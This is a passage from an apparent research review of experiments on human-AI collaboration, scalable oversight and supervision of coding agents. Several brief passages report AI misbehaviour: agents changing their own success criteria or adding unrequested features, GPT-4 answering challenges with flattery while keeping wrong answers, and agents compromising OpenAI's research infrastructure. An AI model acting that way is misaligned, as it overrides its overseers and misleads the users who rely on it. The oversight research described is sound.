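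The agents began with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews, then followed citations until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed, be written in English, and compare people's performance with and without generative AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers, and a Claude model checked samples. The Claude model found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

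As of October 26, 2026, augmentation is +0.53, based on 1,955 measurements, and synergy is −0.35, based on 171 measurements from 54 experiments. The confidence interval for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the earlier one, so synergy has not clearly become worse. But generative AI has not produced synergy on average either. Without eight experiments with unusual results, synergy is −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

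The synergy figure is based on much less evidence than the augmentation figure, because only about one experiment in eight tested the AI alone. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Because peer review takes time, most of these experiments tested models weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

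In experiments that also tested the AI alone, AI helped people much more when it was better than they were. We would expect this if people gain largely by adopting the AI's good answers. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that an AI agent improved doctors' diagnoses most for the rarest diseases, where the doctors' unaided accuracy was lowest.

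Augmentation was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Both augmentation and synergy were larger in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the link between split work and synergy (*p* = 0.031) could be a coincidence. Experiments that split the work may also have differed in other ways.

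### Help for people who oversee AI

AI companies use people's judgements to train models and to check whether they behave safely. As models produce longer and more complex work, the people judging it need help, some of which can come from AI. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. For this purpose, help has to make people better at catching the AI's mistakes, not only raise the average score.

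Xu and colleagues also tested forms of help when they compared people with GPT-5-mini. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar help on tasks such as spotting a model's lies or an agent's unsafe plans. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) let people question a model or check its answer online.

| Experiment | Help | People alone | AI alone | People with help |
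|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two suggested answers, on questions where the AI was unsure | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Three suggested answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Task split into parts | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Conversation with the AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | AI's answer, then online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |

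None of these forms of help put people more than about a point ahead of the AI. The table doesn't show what happened to people's ability to catch errors.

When people answered without help, Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points by using confidence to choose between people's answers and the AI's. Their rules kept the AI's answer at least 93% of the time and rarely selected people's answers on the 8.9% of questions that only people got right. The study can't distinguish the gain from zero, and a study of this size would detect a real gain that small only about one time in twenty.

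Showing people the two answers the AI rated most likely raised their accuracy, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

#### Fewer corrections after help

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. They chose tasks on which an AI scored below 70% in a first test, so that people would have room to contribute. For each item, they took the most common choice among three raters as the human answer. This answer was right and Claude Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have given an accuracy of 78.0%. A second AI would have been less useful than people, because the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other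 than with people's.

Then the researchers gave raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply pick its top answer. The groups' overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

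Raters had trouble picking the right answer even when it was listed. In a lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the responses that chose from the list were correct. Accuracy on unsafe plans by AI agents fell from 89.7% to 81.2% while accuracy on safe plans rose, so a company that looked only at average accuracy could miss the drop.

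Splitting the task worked slightly better. Gemini divided each task into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to people. People corrected fewer of its errors, 21.8% instead of 36.2%, but they also contradicted fewer of its right answers, about 11% instead of 22%. As a result, they finished about a point ahead of Gemini. The researchers paired each form of help with a different model and did not assign the forms randomly, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

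They also tried choosing between finished human and AI answers across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

#### Looking for confirmation

Recchia and colleagues studied what people do when they know that an AI is usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Most knew little about these subjects, and the group's initial accuracy was 55%. After questioning an OpenAI model, they reached 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its first answers.

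Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. They did better than the others when the model's first answer was wrong, but their overall advantage was too small to be clear. This finding was exploratory and needs a new test.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Checking made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An AI's wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and finding support for those may have made the conclusion seem sound.

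Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. The list did not make them more accurate, and experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. Ten other people, who researched without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the AI's answers do not seem to have added much to a web search.

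An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, since people who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise following the model. This strategy helps only when people know things the model does not, so it will help less as models know more.

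### Conversation instead of advice

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on conversation. It analyses data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. Alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

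People gained about 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, meaning improvement that comes from the joint process. They compare against the person alone, so the same gains would count as augmentation in the meta-analyses. But people with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama did better than both Llama alone and people alone. On average, then, there was also synergy in the stricter sense of outperforming both the person and the AI, even with an AI that was clearly better than the people using it.

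Conversation may also help when neither partner starts with the right answer. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, on questions both the person and the AI would probably have missed alone, the pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by following whichever partner was more likely to be right.

For comparison, they applied the same analysis to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. This contrast suggests that being able to ask questions matters, but the two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An experiment that randomly assigned people to conversation or fixed advice on the same questions would be much stronger evidence.

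Recchia and colleagues' first study also used conversation, and its participants still fell short of the model. One likely reason is that they had less knowledge to bring to the conversation than Riedl and Weidmann's participants. Their own score of 55% was close to guessing on two-option questions. Riedl and Weidmann's participants scored almost the same, but on questions from a test that normally offers four options, where guessing would give about 25%.

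Rewording a question may also explain part of the gain. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. A person can get this benefit by asking the question differently, without knowing the answer or spotting an error. A developer could get some of the same benefit by having software ask the model several times.

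Some people were consistently better than others at working with AI. This ability correlated only moderately (0.34) with how well they did alone. It was higher among people whose messages took account of what information the AI had and what it still needed. Riedl and Weidmann connect this to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend. But they scored theory of mind from the messages themselves, so the score may partly measure good prompting. They also did not test whether people could learn it.

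### Practice with feedback

In most experiments, people had little chance to learn how to use the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 questions and no practice. Participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers.

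Studies with this feedback had more synergy, though the evidence was weak. The clearest difference appeared when the AI also explained its answers.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

An explanation may make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. With feedback, people can learn which explanations tend to go with wrong answers. The 2024 meta-analysis averaged over situations with and without feedback, which could be why explanations seemed to make no difference.

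The +0.30 comes from 24 measurements, and its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that offered it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Feedback is also much harder to provide in many jobs than in a laboratory. A radiologist may not find out for months whether a shadow was cancer, and may never hear about the patients who went elsewhere.

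Using question-by-question data from three studies, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that participants came to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful signals about its accuracy. Following the AI more closely could at most bring people up to its level, and to do better than the AI they have to learn where it goes wrong.

Training could also make people better at the task itself. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people who had AI help only during training were later 3.2 percentage points more accurate at unaided diagnosis than people who never had AI help. People who had help only during the task gained more, 7.7 points, but those gains depended on having the AI available.

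### Combining answers that people and AI reach separately

People and AI can also answer separately, as in the tie-breaking procedure that Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses that doctors and five language models had each made without seeing any other answers. They used 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors.

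The method first translates each diagnosis into a standard medical code, so that different names for the same disease match. A diagnosis gets one point for being first on a list, half a point for being second, a third of a point for being third, and so on. The method then multiplies these points by a weight based on how accurate doctors, or the model that made the list, had been on a separate set of cases. The diagnosis with the most points goes to the top of the combined list.

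Doctors and models together made better diagnoses than either did alone, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. When a model's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, an individual doctor included it in 30% to 38% of cases. Groups with several doctors and several models did best.

When doctors used a language model themselves in a 2024 randomised trial, they gained almost nothing from it, although the model alone did better than they did. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that 50 doctors worked through case descriptions with either the model or only their usual resources. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

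Zöller and colleagues combined the doctors' diagnoses with the model's only at the end, so a persuasive wrong answer from the model could not change a doctor's mind. They also based the weights on past results instead of anyone's confidence. A case has many possible diagnoses, so a doctor and a model are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, and when they agree, they are probably right. Shi and colleagues' raters often answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan was safe, where any two wrong answers are the same. These raters were also members of the public, not trained doctors.

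The results may not carry over to a clinic. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* points out that the study used written cases rather than real patients and covered diagnosis but not treatment. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Newer ones might miss fewer of the diagnoses that doctors catch, which would reduce the benefit of adding a doctor.

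Hospitals that cannot collect several separate opinions could still protect some of this independence. A doctor could commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, although doctors who do this still sometimes perform worse than the AI. The AI could also show its evidence without a conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

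### Giving each side different parts

The experiments provide the least evidence on dividing a task in advance so that the person and the AI each do what they are better at. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this. Their average synergy effect was +0.22, but the interval of −0.42 to +0.87 is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps.

More recent attempts show that a good division is hard to find. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into nearly nine parts on average, and sent people the roughly 20% of parts the model was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, although the test had few such questions. It did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model produced sub-tasks about the gardening advice, so nobody was asked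 whether the AI was being deceptive.

In Shi and colleagues' version, the model explained how each part related to the overall goal, which should make that mistake less likely. But on questions about different cultures, it had filled in 96% of the parts before people saw them. So most participants were reviewing the AI's answers, although the design was meant to give them work of their own.

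## When a person leads, or shares the work with an AI of similar ability

In everyday work, people usually decide as they go what they and the AI will each do. *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they worked with Anthropic's Claude, and sometimes other AI tools, on problems from their own jobs. One architect uploaded the plan of a building's shell and asked Claude for a full room layout. Claude produced a floor plan with dimensions. The architect liked the zoning but not how people would move through the lobby and storage areas, and so kept the zoning and rebuilt the walls in Revit, a design program, to fix the rest.

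Human-led and shared work both have five steps: breaking the task down, supplying context, drafting, selecting what to keep, and integrating it with the rest. In human-led work, the person does all of this except some of the drafting. In shared work, the AI also does some of the planning and selecting.

### Which steps move to the AI

People hand drafting to AI first, because they can ask for a draft and still do every other step themselves. Hayati and colleagues tracked 692 pieces of AI output given to professionals, who used 66% unchanged, altered 19% and rejected 15%. Those in legal work altered 41%, about twice the rate in any other field. The study had only 50 participants, so differences between fields may reflect individuals more than professions.

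People can next hand planning to the AI. Students in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) who used AI to plan their academic writing sometimes had it reorder their own points (46%) and sometimes asked it for an outline to start from (54%). The agent in *Human Tool* (2026) takes on more of the planning. It breaks down the task, tracks progress and calls on the person only for important judgements. On a creative task, this raised the average quality score given by a language model from 58.6 to 68.4. The researchers attribute the gain to people spending less time on coordination and more on decisions about the content.

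A person and an AI can also plan together. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a mode in which users agree on a plan with a spreadsheet agent before it changes anything. The 24 participants thought the collaboration went better in this mode, though their opinion is weaker evidence than better spreadsheets would be.

Context is harder to hand over because much of it is in people's heads. Software can collect some of it, but this may make people less involved. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), writers whose AI drew on passages they had highlighted while reading relied on it more than other writers did (0.92 versus 0.71 on a measure of reliance), edited less, and felt less ownership of the text.

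The person still does most of the selecting and integrating. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a guide to ways of dividing work, warns that handing one part to an AI makes that part more efficient but loses its fit with the whole. The person therefore has to review the part against the overall goal. The architect did this in Revit, where Claude could not see it.

Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI models could watch a recording and predict what the professional would do with a piece of output. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting "used unchanged" scores 0.27. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly predicted that professionals would use 71% of the outputs they rejected. An AI that cannot tell which of its drafts will be rejected is poorly suited to choosing among them. *RealCLI* (2026) tested 33 configurations of agents that work through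 typed commands and found that models with similar success rates could differ in how well they collaborated.

### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how people divide work with AI in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Anthropic's analysis tool Clio used a model to answer the researchers' questions about each one, and the researchers received totals for clusters of similar conversations.

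They tested each question on 10 conversations from a public dataset. The model's answers initially matched their own only 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until the match was perfect. But they measured that match on the conversations they had used to improve the wording, so the model is probably less accurate on new ones.

The scale of human agency has five levels. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H2 it needs minimal human input, at H3 the two are equal partners, at H4 the human leads and the AI assists, and at H5 the AI needs a person throughout. The model classified 72% of conversations as H4 and 18% as H1 or H2, leaving about 10% for H3 and H5.

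The 72% may overstate how much people lead. The model's instructions defined H4 as a conversation in which the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". Someone fixing a printer has to report which light is blinking, even if the AI decides every step of the repair. This may be why only 4% of conversations about consumer hardware problems were at H1 or H2, compared with 59% of those about making presentation slides. The sample also leaves out Anthropic's agent products, where AI is likely to do more of the work alone.

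#### What changes with the stakes

The researchers also graded tasks by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage it could do. The table excludes conversations that contained no task to grade, about a third of the total.

| Stakes | Example | Share of tasks | User substantially reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Documentation for a team | 24% | 49% |
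| Consequential | A delicate email to a client | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | A regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

As the stakes rose, people became more involved in most respects. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and requests became more precise. The share of users who accepted the output as it was fell from 21% to 13%. But people broke high-stakes tasks into steps slightly less than they did consequential ones.

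When the stakes were highest, users also reworked the output less and more often just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But many of these users may have had no text to rework because they wanted to understand a contract or a financial decision.

Shao and colleagues count something different from Hayati and colleagues, whose professionals used most AI output unchanged, which may be why the two studies' figures seem to conflict. If someone has Claude revise an email four times and sends the last version, Shao and colleagues would count one conversation with substantial reworking, while Hayati and colleagues could count the final email as used unchanged.

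#### Where collaboration breaks down

Half of the conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The AI alone caused it in 39% of these cases, mostly because it could not do what the user wanted, and the user alone in 19%, nearly always by leaving something out. In the other 42%, problems on both sides compounded each other, typically when a vague request led the AI to misread what the user meant. Missing context is therefore a common cause of friction even when the AI is capable of the task.

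In 79% of conversations with friction, users tried to fix the problem. Challenging the AI's reasoning worked best, leading to a productive outcome 82% of the time, compared with 67% for asking clarifying questions and 62% for repairs, such as correcting the AI or supplying missing material. Rephrasing the request worked less well.

However, a model judged, from the conversation alone, which exchanges were productive. An exchange could look like a useful clarification even if the user talked the AI out of a right answer, or challenged a wrong one and was persuaded to accept it.

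### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

A field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group did check the results. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that 244 junior associates and consultants received invented interview notes and business data on a fictional company's three brands. They had to write the chief executive a memo recommending one brand for investment, and could use GPT-4 however they liked. The researchers logged their exchanges with GPT-4, interviewed them afterwards, and scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was.

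In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) sort the consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it.

| Group | Share | Who decided what | Who decided how | Memo | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Person | Person | Most accurate; persuasive | More about the business problem |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Person | Largely the AI | Less accurate; persuasive | How to work with AI |
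| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI | Less accurate; least persuasive | Neither |

"Centaur" here means someone who kept control of both decisions. Jadad's Centaur, in which a human leads and an AI contributes, would probably also include some of the cyborgs.

One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs used GPT-4 at every stage, assigning it roles, splitting the work into modules and arguing with its conclusions. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of self-automators accepted the result unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits.

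None of the consultants let the AI decide what to do while they decided how to do it. Candelon and colleagues infer that people who let AI decide what to do tend to let it decide how as well. That fits this task, but the arrangement exists elsewhere. For example, the Human Tool agent decides which questions to ask a person, who then decides how to answer them.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so the experiment does not show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Consultants who already understood the problem may have had less reason to hand it over. The experiment also included only about 34 centaurs. Their advantage depended partly on GPT-4 sometimes recommending the wrong brand. With an AI that nearly always chose correctly, the self-automators might have been the most accurate. The findings on learning seem to come mainly from the logs and interviews, and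 would be stronger with a later test of what each group could do without AI.

### What sharing the work costs

Coordinating with an AI takes effort. Hayati and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with the collaboration when they worked on something else while the AI generated output. The correlation was weak (−0.24), and harder tasks may have caused both the parallel work and the dissatisfaction. Participants who said they had a clear plan before using AI tended to work alone for longer at the start of each step. This may be an easy way to reduce coordination, since they needed the AI's output at fewer points.

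People also spend more of their time checking work as they spend less of it drafting. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people at an academic institute three times over about six months. By the end, participants consulted AI on 74% of difficult problems. The researchers suggest that verifying work was replacing producing it as the main constraint.

People who find checking tedious can drift from sharing the work into accepting drafts. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in 302 people who had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each prompt, they rated how confident they were of completing the essay alone and how much they trusted the AI. Over the session, their confidence generally fell and their trust rose.

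Park and colleagues found that writers whose confidence kept falling were more likely to ask the AI to edit their text directly, while those who lost confidence and then recovered it asked more often for feedback. Writers whose confidence stayed steady contributed more of the final text than the other groups, both by the researchers' measure and in their own view. Asking for feedback may protect a writer's confidence, or confident writers may prefer feedback. The researchers can't tell which, because they did not assign writers to ask for either feedback or edits.

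A person who checks the work may still trust it too much. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes 72 of the consulting firm's employees who questioned GPT-4's answers on the brand task. Its replies first added statistics supporting its original recommendation. When the consultants pushed further, the replies included apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion, and then used a wider range of arguments. Candelon and colleagues found that cyborgs sometimes accepted a wrong answer after asking the AI to check its own work.

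GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond differently. But with any model, asking for more evidence may make a person more confident without making the answer more likely to be right, if all the evidence comes from the system that produced the answer. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having a separate AI criticise the first one's output.

### Choosing the AI's role by risk and complexity

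Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a rule for deciding when an AI should act alone, assist or challenge. The choice depends on the task's risk (how bad a mistake would be) and its complexity (how difficult and ambiguous the task is). Each has three levels, which form a grid with these corners:

| | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | The AI acts alone, as in approving routine time-off requests | The AI assists, as in brainstorming |
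| **High risk** | The AI does routine work under strict human oversight, as in dispensing medication | The person leads and the AI challenges their reasoning, as in medical diagnosis |

Tasks in the middle, such as inspecting infrastructure, mostly call for an assistant. People's preferences can override the grid. A parent may want to read a bedtime story even if an AI could do it, and a patient may want a nurse's company however well a machine diagnoses.

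A wrong recommendation in the brand memo could waste a large investment, and the evidence is ambiguous, so the task is high-risk and highly complex. Under the rule, the consultant leads and the AI challenges the consultant's choice.

The experiment supports the first half of this advice, since the consultants who kept the most control were the most accurate. It does not test the second half, because the centaurs mainly used GPT-4 for background, methods and polishing, and other consultants who argued with it were challenging the AI's choice. To follow the advice, a consultant would choose a brand from the notes and then ask an AI to make the best case for the other two. This would keep the consultant's first judgement independent, but a persuasive AI could talk the consultant out of a right answer.

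The memo also contains smaller tasks, such as calculating a growth rate. The rule might let an AI do this simple calculation alone if a mistake would do little harm. But a wrong growth rate could change the whole recommendation, so the calculation is low-risk only if somebody would notice the error. Whoever applies the rule has to decide how much a mistake in one part could affect the rest of the memo.

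Its largest omission is the AI's ability, which neither side of the grid measures, even though Afroogh and colleagues say an AI's role should fit its capabilities. If an AI chose the right brand 95% of the time and consultants working alone did so 70% of the time, the rule would still leave the choice to the consultants. To improve on the AI's accuracy, they would have to beat a break-even ratio of 19 to 1. The rule is therefore most useful when the person is at least as good as the AI, or when a company has reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge.

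The advice on intermediate risk is also shaky. Afroogh and colleagues say that working entirely without AI is never justified, yet recommend avoiding AI for some intermediate-risk cases with high uncertainty. They base this recommendation on Dai and Singh's research on patients, where "risk" seems to mean how likely a patient is to be ill, so it does not obviously apply to tasks where mistakes would do moderate harm.

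### What people have to keep, and what they choose to keep

When a person leads and the AI is weaker, the person has to keep nearly every function, because the AI would plan, choose and check badly. When the AI is about as good as the person, fewer functions depend on the person's ability.

People still have to tell the AI things like a client's hatred of open-plan lobbies, or record them where it can look them up. They also have to check its work as long as it makes mistakes they can recognise. On average, though, experiments found synergy when people started out better than the AI, so checking will probably improve accuracy less as the AI catches up. People also have to make some of the choices while models are so poor at predicting which of their own drafts a professional will reject.

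Other functions stay with people only because the AI lacks access, a limit that could disappear without the AI becoming more intelligent. The architect had to rebuild the walls partly because Claude was not connected to Revit. An agent that could operate the program might do that part of the work, and the architect would then need to check the result.

People keep much of the drafting by choice. The centaur who calculated a growth rate in Excel could have asked GPT-4 to do it. Some centaurs worried about relying too much on AI, and some felt uneasy about taking credit for its work. Writing a first draft can also help a person work out what they think, or help a junior employee learn the job. These reasons still apply when the AI can draft as well as the person.

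Setting goals is also partly a choice. An AI could propose a sensible brief for the building, but the client decides whether more storage is worth a smaller lobby, because the client will pay for the building and use it. The client and the architect keep the power to stop the work for the same reason. The architect also has to explain the design and answer for it, whoever drew the walls, and that is easier after taking part in the decisions than after approving a finished plan.

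## When the AI does the work and a person supervises

If an agent could draw the whole building, the architect would mainly write the brief and check the finished plans. Supervised AI work like this is most developed in software and AI research. Programmers' tools record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change, so researchers can see what happens to supervision when agents produce more than people can read.

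### The supervisor's cycle

Sheridan, who helped devise the 1978 levels of automation, also described how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) revised this cycle for coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on a task from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads on the subject from May to August 2026.

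The cycle starts when the developer specifies the task. Operators of older automation translated their plans into commands, but a coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language. The agent may guess at anything the plan leaves out, so developers list what it must leave alone as well as what it should build. Some first have the agent ask them about missing details.

Next, the developer sets the conditions for approval. One Reddit user writes them in a single line: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes." Developers can put these conditions in written instructions, but an agent may stop following them as its working memory fills up. A script that runs a test after every edit is more reliable, and the agent gets the error before it builds on the mistake.

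While the agent works, the developer can monitor its reasoning, commands and file changes. The agent may get stuck, change its own success criteria or add features that nobody requested. But people do not always watch. Park and colleagues added "Wait" as a separate stage because participants left agents running while they planned another task or watched YouTube.

When something goes wrong, the developer can send a correction, fix the code by hand, or stop the agent and revise the plan. Fixing the code by hand makes sense when the edit takes less time than explaining it. A long series of corrections can make matters worse, because the agent starts building on its own earlier assumptions.

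Such exceptions are common on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some exceptions extend well beyond one task. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

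When the agent finishes, the developer verifies its work by running tests, reading the code and trying the new feature to check that the result is what they wanted. Code can pass every test and still be repetitive or hard to maintain. To judge these qualities, the developer also has to understand the rest of the program, much of which agents may have written. One developer regularly rewrites a risky function by hand to keep that understanding.

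Finally, the developer accepts the work and may be blamed if it fails. Some developers also record the agent's mistakes in a file that the agent reads before the next task.

Developers hand parts of almost every step to software or to other agents:

| Step | What some developers delegate | What some developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Finding gaps in a draft plan | The goal, and sometimes an outline of the code |
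| Set conditions for approval | Running tests at fixed points | Deciding what counts as finished |
| Monitor | Noticing that an agent is stuck | Reading its reasoning to learn how to direct it |
| Handle exceptions | Sending routine faults back for correction | Unusual problems, and small edits |
| Verify | First reviews, each looking for one kind of fault | A final review against their intent |
| Accept | Recording lessons for later tasks | Deciding that the work is good enough |

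These examples come from individual developers, so they show that these habits are possible, but not how common they are. Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of the habits led to better software.

Some developers have models from different companies review each other's work, because each tends to miss different errors. This probably helps less than it seems to. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Claude's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

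### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

A company can start more agents within minutes, but finding another person who understands its code takes much longer. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

Suppose a team has five reviewers who can each spend 10 hours a week checking agents' work, and a proper review of one change takes half an hour. The team can then review 100 changes a week. If agents produce 200 and the team keeps its standard, the queue grows by 100 changes a week. After ten weeks, it would contain ten weeks of review work.

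The team could instead review every change but spend less time on each. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, and a half-hour review catches 70% of the faulty ones. Suppose also that another half-hour would catch 70% of the rest, and that shorter reviews follow the same curve.

| Changes per week | Minutes per change | Faulty changes caught | Faulty changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70% | 3 |
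| 200 | 15 | 45% | 11 |
| 400 | 7.5 | 26% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 11% | 89 |

Ten times as much output leads to about thirty times as many accepted faults, because there are ten times as many faults to find and reviewers catch a much smaller share of them.

The last row is probably too optimistic. A reviewer may need more than three minutes just to understand what a change is for, so a three-minute review could catch almost nothing. The record would still show that a person approved all 1,000 changes. Automation bias could reduce the catch rate further.

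Better agents would help, but the team might still accept more faulty changes than it did originally. If only one change in 100 were faulty, it would accept about 9 faulty changes out of 1,000, three times the original number. That may be worthwhile for ten times the output, depending on how much harm the faults could cause.

The team could also review only the riskiest changes. Suppose it can identify the riskiest 100 of the 1,000 changes, and these contain half of the 100 faulty ones. Reviewing each of these for half an hour would catch 35 faulty changes, compared with 11 when reviewers spend three minutes on every change. But somebody would have to judge risk accurately beforehand, and the team would have to admit that no person will read the other 900.

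### What happened when a company doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main program.

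The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

The researchers' main estimate is that using AI made a developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. They compared the change in each developer's productivity after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. The exact effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

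The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, because more people were also contributing code. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews spread from about 19% to 84%.

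The amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. The table converts them to approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

| What people did | Earlier, of 100 | April 2026, of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
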